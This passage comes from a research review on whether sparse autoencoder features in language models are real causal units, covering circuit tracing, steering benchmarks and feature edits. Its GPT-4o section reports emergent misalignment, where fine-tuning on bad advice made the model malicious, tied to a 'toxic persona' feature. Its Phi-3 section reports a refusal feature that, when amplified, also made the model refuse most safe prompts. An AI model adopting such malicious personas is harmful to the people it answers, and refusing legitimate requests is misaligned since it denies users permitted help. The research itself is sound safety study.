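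Crowdworkers also rated SAE features as more interpretable than neurons, and features from the circuits as more interpretable than random features. In sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where a clause separates the subject from its verb, some features seem to detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly favour matching verbs, while others seem to detect where the clause ends and carry the subject's number to that point. But the researchers limited this circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label it by hand, and its faithfulness was only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

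The same paper contains the clearest practical use of features in this debate. The researchers trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier could succeed by learning either profession or gender, and it mostly learned gender. On a balanced test set, its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession 61.9%.

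The researchers then found the 67-feature circuit behind the classifier's answers and read through the texts that activated each feature. They judged that 55 of the features had nothing to do with profession. Many of these responded to gender, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. The researchers ablated all 55 without using any biographies that would separate gender from profession.

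| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one the classifier labelled least accurately, out of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. Neurons gave a worse result, even though the researchers used the gender labels to choose them. When they used those labels to choose 55 features, profession accuracy was 88.5%, the same as when people chose features knowing only what the features responded to.

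This supports the view that features are working parts because the readers' labels predicted what removing the features would do. However, the behaviour was that of a classifier the researchers attached to the model. The classifier's errors show that it gets information about gender through these features, but Pythia's own next-token predictions may depend on them less.

### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

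Anthropic's later work traces computations across layers in a much larger model. It uses transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input using sparse features, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations at one point in the model. The results are therefore evidence about SAE features only to the extent that the two kinds of feature are alike.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

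$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where *a* with superscript ℓ′ holds the activations of the features that read from layer ℓ′, and the matrix in front of it holds what those features write to layer ℓ. Letting one feature write to many layers shortens the chains that researchers have to follow. A model may strengthen the same piece of information at several successive layers, and this transcoder can represent all of that with a single feature.

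Researchers can then replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder, keeping the attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. For a small 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. The set left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, had 30 million features.

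A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns at their original values, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. The corrected version now gives exactly the same output as the original model. This agreement is no evidence that the two work in the same way, because the corrections force it. Their purpose is to make the connections between features simple. The direct effect of feature *s* on feature *t* is now the activation of *s* times a fixed weight:

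$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If a feature for Texas has an activation of 5, for example, and its connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a weight of 0.4, it adds 2 to the "Austin" feature's input. The total input is the sum of all such contributions, including those from the errors and the input tokens, so researchers can trace an answer backwards one connection at a time. The full diagram, called an attribution graph, can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. An algorithm removes the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

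Lindsey and colleagues treat such a graph as a hypothesis about Haiku and test it by changing features in Haiku itself. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer, and there is also a shortcut to the answer. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, but the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku continued with something other than a capital.

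The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. Haiku output "Sacramento". An edit that only damaged the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted state. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed larger edits.

In another test, Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" at the line break changed the final word, but the same edit at other tokens had no effect. The researchers then added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word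 70% of the time. However, they found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder had missed them or because the model does not always plan.

A feature involved in addition shows how specific these predictions can be. It responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, so that the sum ends in 5. It was also active in an academic citation, just before the year 1995. The journal's volume number was 36, and the year before its first volume was 1959, which add up to 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding numbers that both end in 9, the model changed the year to 1998. The citation alone gives little reason to expect a feature for addition. Not all the arithmetic tests went as predicted. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if both numbers ended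 in 9. By the same logic, suppressing those for the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

Some of this evidence is weaker because it relies on strong edits. To suppress features, the researchers usually set them to a negative multiple of their original value, which goes further than removing them. When they replaced features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" in English, French and Chinese prompts, they used 6 times the natural activation, and the answer didn't change until about 4 times.

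Their method also guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the model. It holds activations at the edited values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs more systematically and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. Edits to the corrected replacement model and the original model had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so short steps in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

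Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

OpenAI's main contribution to this case is a study of emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) to write insecure code may also become malicious on unrelated topics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

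To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training. They ran the SAE on the model before and after fine-tuning, with 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They then ranked the features by how much their mean activation rose, averaged over nine misaligned models, each trained on a different kind of obviously bad code or advice. Finally, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 10 that produced the most misalignment with at most 10% of answers incoherent.

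The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in the original training text. It also responds strongly to prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. Adding the feature's direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

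The researchers chose these features for their ability to make the original model misaligned, so the selection method partly guaranteed the first result. The second is more informative because it connects the features to misalignment that fine-tuning produced. But subtracting a feature as strongly as the model can tolerate while staying coherent can push it well below zero, so this test does not measure how much of the misalignment came from the feature's actual increase during fine-tuning.

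Different features also produced different kinds of bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. A third feature, for sarcasm in fiction, had the strongest effect on how often the model gave absurd answers. Models trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in this feature than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and they also gave more absurd answers. Wang and colleagues call this link suggestive because they had only one training run for each dataset.

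The toxic persona feature also predicted misalignment. The increase in its activation during fine-tuning separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activation rose substantially even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. These results are correlational, but they are what one would expect if the feature were part of the cause of misalignment.

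Wang and colleagues propose an explanation for all of these results. During its original training, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Because malicious characters are more likely to give bad advice, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the features for such characters, which also brings out their other behaviour. Reasoning models that OpenAI trained to give bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning, which fits the explanation. The researchers add that they have a limited understanding of how these features lead to behaviour, and that improving it may require studying circuits.

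*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the comparison in several other models. It reported that fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to get around restrictions in every model, and weakened features for refusal and empathy. This makes it less likely that the persona features were a quirk of one SAE or of GPT-4o. However, most of the features that changed the most had no apparent connection with alignment and concerned things like the structure of a conversation. A large change in activation is therefore a poor guide to which features matter, and researchers have to intervene on the features to find out.

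### Selected successes

In these studies, researchers predicted an effect from what a feature responds to, and the effect was specific. Usually, strengthening the feature produced the behaviour and weakening the feature reduced it. General damage to the model would explain some loss of performance, but not an answer of "Sacramento" or a classifier that gets better at recognising professions.

One objection is that the researchers selected their successes. With millions of features, many possible prompts and a free choice of steering strength, they could find some striking examples even if most features did nothing. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are "undoubtedly a biased sample". Wang and colleagues point out that theirs was a fairly easy problem, in which they already knew the bad behaviour, could detect it automatically and had changed the model only briefly.

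Their main reply is that one well-tested example is enough to show that a model can compute something through features. Lindsey and colleagues add that they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention, and that they tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing the cases. If they kept to that order, they did not choose a case because its intervention had worked. Wang and colleagues can point to consistent results from their search. When they ranked features by their activation on the fine-tuning data, without using the prompts that reveal misalignment, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100.

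This is a good answer to the objection that the individual results are flukes, and the random sample of poems supports it because the researchers reported the failures there too. It is much weaker evidence that features are the basic units of the model's computation in general. Circuit tracing gave no satisfying account of three-quarters of the prompts. On those prompts, the transcoder may have missed the relevant features, or the important steps may have been in the attention patterns, which the method does not explain. The model's computation there may not divide into features of this kind at all, and the successful cases cannot rule that out.

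## The case that features are levers whose effects must be measured separately

Researchers who treat features as levers think a feature can be useful for controlling a model even if the texts that activate it are a poor guide to what it does. They can accept most of the successes in Claude and GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues, for instance, chose the toxic persona feature by its measured effect, as someone looking for a lever would. The disagreement is about whether labels predict the effects of typical features, which nobody selected for striking results.

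### Responding to a word and promoting it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature one score for what it responds to and another for what it does to the output. Both scores start from a list of the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction most directly favours. The list comes from the logit lens, a shortcut that applies the model's final normalisation (LN) and output matrix to the direction as if there were no layers in between:

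$$\ell_i = \text{top 20 tokens of}\;\; W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\text{LN}(d_i)$$

The *input score* measures how far the feature responds to the tokens on its own list. The researchers take up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and collect the most activating token from each. If *T* is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that appear on the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell_i|}{|T|}$$

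The *output score* measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model favour a token from the list. The researchers run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's activation by 10 times the largest activation of any feature there. They then find the listed token that the model ranks highest. If that token has rank *r* and probability *p* in a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens,

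$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The vocabulary is large, so the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any highly ranked token, and the output score is roughly the rise in that token's probability.

Two features in Gemma 2 show how much input and output scores can differ. One, in layer 8, responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it made the model continue "She saw" with text about a girl whose hair was a mess.

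Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

This is partly because both scores use the same list, so a feature can do well on both only if it responds to the same tokens it promotes. But a language model predicts the next token, and a word rarely follows itself. A feature that promotes "hair" is useful just before the word appears, when the model is processing a different word. The few features with high scores on both often promoted words that usually accompany the ones they respond to. For example, one that responds to "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

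A low output score therefore doesn't show that a feature has no effect. A feature in the middle layers may work through later layers and promote tokens that the logit lens doesn't list. The score is better at finding features that push directly towards particular words, which is often what people want for steering.

Filtering features by output score does help with steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many listed tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing features at random made no significant difference. The test is somewhat circular, because the same list of tokens is used to calculate the score and to measure success.

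AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, gives a more independent test because another language model judges whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. In the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, removing features with an output score below 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, though plain prompting scored about 1.07. The abstract claims a larger, two- to threefold improvement because, for AxBench, it uses the lower baselines published with the benchmark, 0.191 and 0.140. The filter discards concept-feature pairs, so the higher average covers fewer concepts, and someone still has to find better features for the rest.

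### Predicting a wrong answer and correcting it

A feature's activation can be an equally poor guide to its effect when the behaviour is answering a question wrongly. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict errors in multiple-choice questions, then tested whether editing those features changed the answers. They used eight datasets and two Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Classifiers trained on feature activations at the last token of the prompt distinguished wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.715, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

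Many of the predictive features tracked something incidental, such as the letter of the correct option, the wording of the prompt or the order of the options. The researchers gave each feature a risk score for such artefacts and dropped those with high scores. From the rest, they chose the 55 that predicted errors in several datasets and had decoder directions relevant to the choice between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. They set each feature to zero, set it to its average or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations, and did the same to randomly chosen features that were active on the test questions. The margin in the table is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one.

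| Features edited | Tokens edited | Edits | Average size of change in margin | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Question or options | 41,280 | 0.187 | 35 | 36 |
| Random active | Question or options | 28,545 | 0.146 | 8 | 13 |
| Selected | Final token | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Random active | Final token | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |

The selected features moved the margin more than random ones did at the question and the options. They also corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. Both differences were statistically reliable, but the edits also made as many correct answers wrong as they fixed. When the researchers adjusted for the size of the edits, the advantage in margin remained clear only at the options. The random features moved the margin more than the selected ones did at the final token, where the model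 is about to answer.

A large effect on the margin did not make features better at correcting errors either. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false answers, and edited the features it picked at the final token. These edits moved the margin by 1.76 on average, over ten times as much as edits to the selected features, but they corrected only five answers and introduced nine new errors. Of the features HalluSAE relied on, 95.5% failed the test for artefacts in every setting. A feature may therefore predict errors and strongly affect the answer without causing those errors.

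### The same edit in different contexts

Even a feature with a real effect may not push the output in a consistent direction. Ablation always removes the same decoder direction, but later layers transform that change in ways that depend on the rest of the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* examines how much the result varies in one layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each feature, the researchers took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, ablated it and recorded the change in every logit as a vector Δ. The average cosine between these vectors shows how well they agree:

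$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

*C* is 1 when ablation always changes the logits in the same direction, which the researchers call a directed ray, and near zero when the changes are unrelated. *C* can also be low when the changes follow a more complicated pattern, so the researchers checked whether the changes lay along one line with opposite signs, fell into a few clusters, or varied within a few dimensions.

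The study compared value-like features with pointer-like features. The value-like features came from a search for features that control which country the model associates with a city, so one might expect them to favour the same words each time. The pointer-like features were active on nearly all prompts in tasks such as copying an earlier word or applying an invented rule.

Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, only 25 were directed rays. Depending on the type of SAE, between 14% and 36% had effects with some simpler structure, which usually spanned several dimensions. Of the 239 pointer-like features, three were rays, and nearly all the others had diffuse effects or no pattern the tests could identify. These counts depend on thresholds the researchers chose, but changing the thresholds modestly is unlikely to make rays common.

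The copying result makes sense because a feature that helps the model copy must make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" in another, so it can help consistently without favouring any particular word. Ablating each task's set of features together reduced accuracy on that task, so these features do have an effect, even though it is diffuse. But that diffuseness makes adding one fixed vector a poor way to control copying. The inconsistency cannot be an artefact of excessive steering, because ablation starts from the feature's natural activation.

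### Changing the strength and combining features

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with the feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that this test is one cell of a grid. The columns are different strengths, and the rows are the single feature, several features together, and random directions. Varying the strength within a row sometimes shows an effect that no one would expect from the label.

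Their clearest example is a feature in the chat version of the same Gemma model. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because it responds to text in which the model says it has no personal feelings. When they asked the model what fascinates it, 97.2% of the unsteered answers contained a disclaimer. Steering against the feature, with a vector about a quarter as long as the average residual stream vector, lowered this to 61.1%, as expected from the label. But it also made the model speak as "we" in all 36 steered answers, compared with 5.6% of the unsteered ones. The steered answers were as varied in vocabulary as ordinary text.

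Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B, using an SAE from the public Qwen-Scope collection, and got a less clear result. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's nature contained a disclaimer. Strong suppression reduced this to 3.1%. Amplification also reduced it, to 34.4% at a moderate strength and to zero at a high one, although it should have kept the rate high. At the moderate strength, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Most of these answers soon began repeating phrases, and only 12 of 96 were free of such problems, compared with 89 of 96 unsteered answers. A standard check for repeated words and very short answers flagged none of them, so published steering results that rely on such checks may overstate how coherent the text was.

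It is unclear how common such changes of effect are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent case. Their explanation is that steering strong enough to change Qwen's style already damages its text, which would hide any other cases. Another feature they tested closely, for humans creating art, behaved much as its label suggests. Words about minds and meaning appeared in none of the answers when the feature was strongly suppressed, in 50% without steering and in 98.6% when it was moderately amplified.

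Testing features one at a time can also miss what they do together. In Qwen, suppressing any one of three features, for philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder, left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When the researchers suppressed all three at the same strength, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of ingredients. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 outputs. Pushing along a random direction distorted the residual stream by about as much, but produced the codes in only 6 of 2,400 outputs. Suppressing five other sets of three features produced none in 360 outputs, although it caused ordinary kinds of breakdown more often. Seven cases is not many, and six of them came from two prompts.

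### Side effects of a refusal feature

A feature's usefulness as a lever also depends on its side effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, more reliable at refusing harmful requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the sixth layer and recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, which gave them fewer than 100 candidates. They amplified these features, measured refusals on 250 prompts and chose the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect. They then fixed its activation at 10 or 12. They say that a feature "mediates" refusal if changing it reliably changes refusal in an interpretable way, which this report calls a claim of control.

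| | Unsteered | Fixed at 10 | Fixed at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

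The feature clearly controls refusal, and its effect generalised from one request about a Molotov cocktail to other kinds of harm and to attacks spread over up to ten turns of conversation. But it did not make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Setting the feature to 10 raised refusals by 32 percentage points on unsafe prompts and by 35 points on safe ones. At 12, the model refused more than two-thirds of safe prompts.

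The losses on the benchmarks are harder to explain. The researchers found no refusals there, so the model was answering more questions incorrectly. On MMLU, it became far more likely to choose option C, and at a setting of 12 its score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The Phi-3 results are good evidence that steering changes refusal and reasoning, including arithmetic, together, but weaker evidence that the two share a mechanism in the unsteered model. O'Brien and colleagues tested another explanation for the lower benchmark scores by amplifying a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety. The scores fell again, in some cases by more. This suggests that performance generally suffers when a feature is held at a high value on every prompt, including prompts on which it would normally be inactive. The feature's direction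 may overlap with directions that later layers use for other tasks, or a push of this size may disturb those layers whatever its direction. In Qwen, both seem to matter. Random pushes cut the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, while the placeholder codes appeared mainly when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed particular features together.

One practical remedy is to steer only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest triggering steering with features that are active on unsafe prompts. The system only reads a trigger feature's activation, so that feature only has to be associated with unsafe prompts, whereas the feature the system then amplifies has to control refusals.

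### Forecasting side effects

Another remedy is to choose features that are likely to have few side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tests whether such features can be identified without steering with every candidate. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added the feature's decoder direction once at the last token of many contexts and measured stability and collateral. *Stability* is the average absolute cosine between the logit change in each context and the mean change, so it is 1 if every change lies along the same line. *Collateral* is the number of features in a later layer whose activations change noticeably, divided by the size of the logit change.

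Duan then tried to predict both measures from properties of a feature that can be measured without steering. These included how closely the feature's direction resembles others in the dictionary, which features tend to be active alongside it and how strongly its direction acts on the logits. In all four models, the predictions were better than those based only on how often or how strongly the feature is active. To test whether the predictions are useful in practice, Duan ranked features that were not used to fit the predictor, then compared those predicted to be cleanest with those predicted to be messiest on new text.

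| Model | Stability: clean / messy | Collateral: clean / messy | Reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.486 / 4.010 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 | Stability |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 | Collateral |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 | Collateral |

The groups contained only 25 to 32 features each, and some of the differences are small. In Gemma, the features that the predictor rated clean were slightly *less* stable, though the difference was not statistically reliable. The evidence for lower collateral in GPT-2 is weaker than that for higher stability, and the collateral advantage shrank when Duan doubled the strength of the push. The method may therefore be less useful for edits as strong as those in Phi-3.

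Stability is much lower in the two larger models, but this comparison cannot show that size is the reason. The models also differ in SAE type, and adding the decoder direction once is a larger change relative to ordinary activations in some models than in others.

No single property was the best predictor in every model. In GPT-2, the best predictor was how crowded the dictionary is around the feature's direction, while collateral in Pythia and Llama depended more on how strongly the direction acts on the logits. Results also varied with the dictionary used for a given model. When Duan replaced Llama's SAEs of about 32,000 features with ones of about 128,000, side effects were still predictable, but choosing features by the predictions no longer reduced collateral and instead improved stability.

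## The case that features are one description among many

Sceptics of SAEs expect results to depend on the choice of dictionary, as Duan's did. There are infinitely many ways to write an activation vector as a sum of directions, and they think an SAE finds one that suits its training objective. Its features may be readable and even useful, but the sceptics see no more reason to treat them as the model's own variables than to treat vectors from other methods that way.

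If the model computes with SAE features, they should be better than simpler vectors for steering the model and for locating the steps of a known task. Random directions should do clearly worse, and two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with other ways to detect a concept and to make a model write about it. They used two layers from each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

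For the detection task, GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that included the concept, while Gemma's ordinary answers served as negative examples. The test set also contained passages that used a related word in a different sense. For the steering task, Gemma answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

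$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer that scores 0 on any of these gets 0 overall. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one for each concept using half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half.

The simplest alternative was a difference-of-means vector. Templeton and colleagues had compared this method with features in Claude 3 Sonnet using only a few texts, while Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept. They also tested LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and their own method, ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction to detect the concept and steer towards it.

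| Method | Steering, 2B (layers 10 / 20) | Steering, 9B (layers 20 / 31) | Steering, average | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 / 0.731 | 1.075 / 1.072 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.637 / 0.641 | 0.602 / 0.580 | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 / 0.509 | 0.630 / 0.401 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 / 0.178 | 0.322 / 0.158 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
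| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.177 / 0.151 | 0.191 / 0.140 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.166 / 0.132 | 0.186 / 0.143 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 / 0.091 | 0.108 / 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

SAE features did badly at both tasks. Using the labelled examples to choose a better feature for each concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. This fits the distinction between what a feature responds to and what it causes. Linear probes also showed this gap, since they were among the best detectors but steered even worse than SAE features.

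These results are stronger evidence against SAEs as a steering tool than against features as causes. Prompting also works by changing the model's activations, so if the model computes with features, a prompt would work through them too. The comparison with difference-of-means vectors is more relevant because both methods add a single direction. The gap is smaller in that comparison, with the difference-of-means vector beating the SAE feature on 58.7% of concepts when ties count as half. Prompting's advantage grew in the larger model mainly because prompting improved, while the SAE scores hardly changed.

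The labels may also have lowered the SAE scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the poor scores. A feature with a wrong label would fail the test even if it had a strong and specific effect.

Two replies try to choose features better. When Arad and colleagues filtered features by output score, SAE features in the 9-billion-parameter model did better than ReFT-r1 at layer 31, though still worse at layer 20. But even their unfiltered scores were higher than the published ones. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this, so a small gap between their scores and the published ones means little.

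Jørgensen and Hansen, in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the feature labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They treated each feature as a classifier, matched it with the tag it predicted best, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as the published LoRA results but below prompting. Most of the gap with prompting disappeared on the part of the score that measures whether the text includes the concept.

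Jørgensen and Hansen had also filtered features by output score, but leaving out this filter made only a modest difference. Most of the features they chose for what they respond to therefore also had the expected effect, which counts against the view that activations are a poor guide to effects. However, they started with features and kept the tags that matched best, whereas someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find no good feature for it. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, so the concepts may have been easier. Choosing several features is harder still. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (2026)* reports that, with existing ranking methods, steering did not consistently improve as researchers added more of the top-ranked features.

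### Locating the steps of a task

Steering scores don't show whether features match the steps of a computation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests this by starting with a hypothesis about the algorithm a model uses. For two-digit addition, the hypothesis includes a variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, and 30 + 47 does not. If certain features represent the carry, copying their values from the second problem into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of these edits that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

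One method, distributed alignment search, uses these edits to learn new directions for each variable. For SAE features, the researchers instead learned a mask that selects which features to copy. They learned masks the same way for the coordinates of the residual stream, so the comparison between features and coordinates does not depend on the selection method. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates "neurons", but they are not the MLP neurons described earlier. As a baseline, the researchers copied the whole vector.

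The table gives some of the average scores across layers, with Gemma 2 2B first and Llama 3.1 8B second. The multiple-choice questions are simple ones about an object's colour.

| Variable | Learned directions | Coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option | 77 / 77 | 63 / 66 | 51 / 58 | 44 / 46 |
| Letter of the correct option | 95 / 94 | 84 / 86 | 73 / 80 | 61 / 77 |
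| Carry in two-digit addition | 31 / 54 | 33 / 47 | 32 / 38 | 29 / 35 |
| Continent of a city | 75 / 75 | 66 / 68 | 64 / 64 | 48 / 53 |

Coordinates had higher average scores than SAE features in all 16 comparisons, which covered eight variables in two models. At each method's best layer, SAE features led in three cases, by one point each time.

This is surprising, because there is no obvious reason for single coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything. But a mask can select many coordinates, and a large enough selection may capture most of the relevant directions. SAEs may also lose information needed for the task. Makelov and colleagues found this with ReLU SAEs trained on general text, and the SAEs in this benchmark also came from general-purpose collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

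The learned directions have an unfair advantage because training optimises them for the score itself, but they are still a useful standard. For the multiple-choice variables, they show that the activations contain something that behaves much like the hypothesised variable, and that SAE features isolate it less well. For addition, every method was at chance in Gemma, which may mean that the model doesn't carry a one when it adds. Defenders of SAEs can therefore argue that a dictionary should be judged on the variables the model uses, including those nobody thought to look for. But this doesn't explain why SAE features did worse than the learned directions on the multiple-choice variables.

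A later competition on the same benchmark suggests a problem for any method based on directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task (2025)* reports substantial improvements from methods that located variables with nonlinear functions. If a model stores a variable in a nonlinear form, a single decoder direction cannot isolate it. But a flexible function could do some of the computation itself, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the method describes the model more accurately.

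### Negative results on detection

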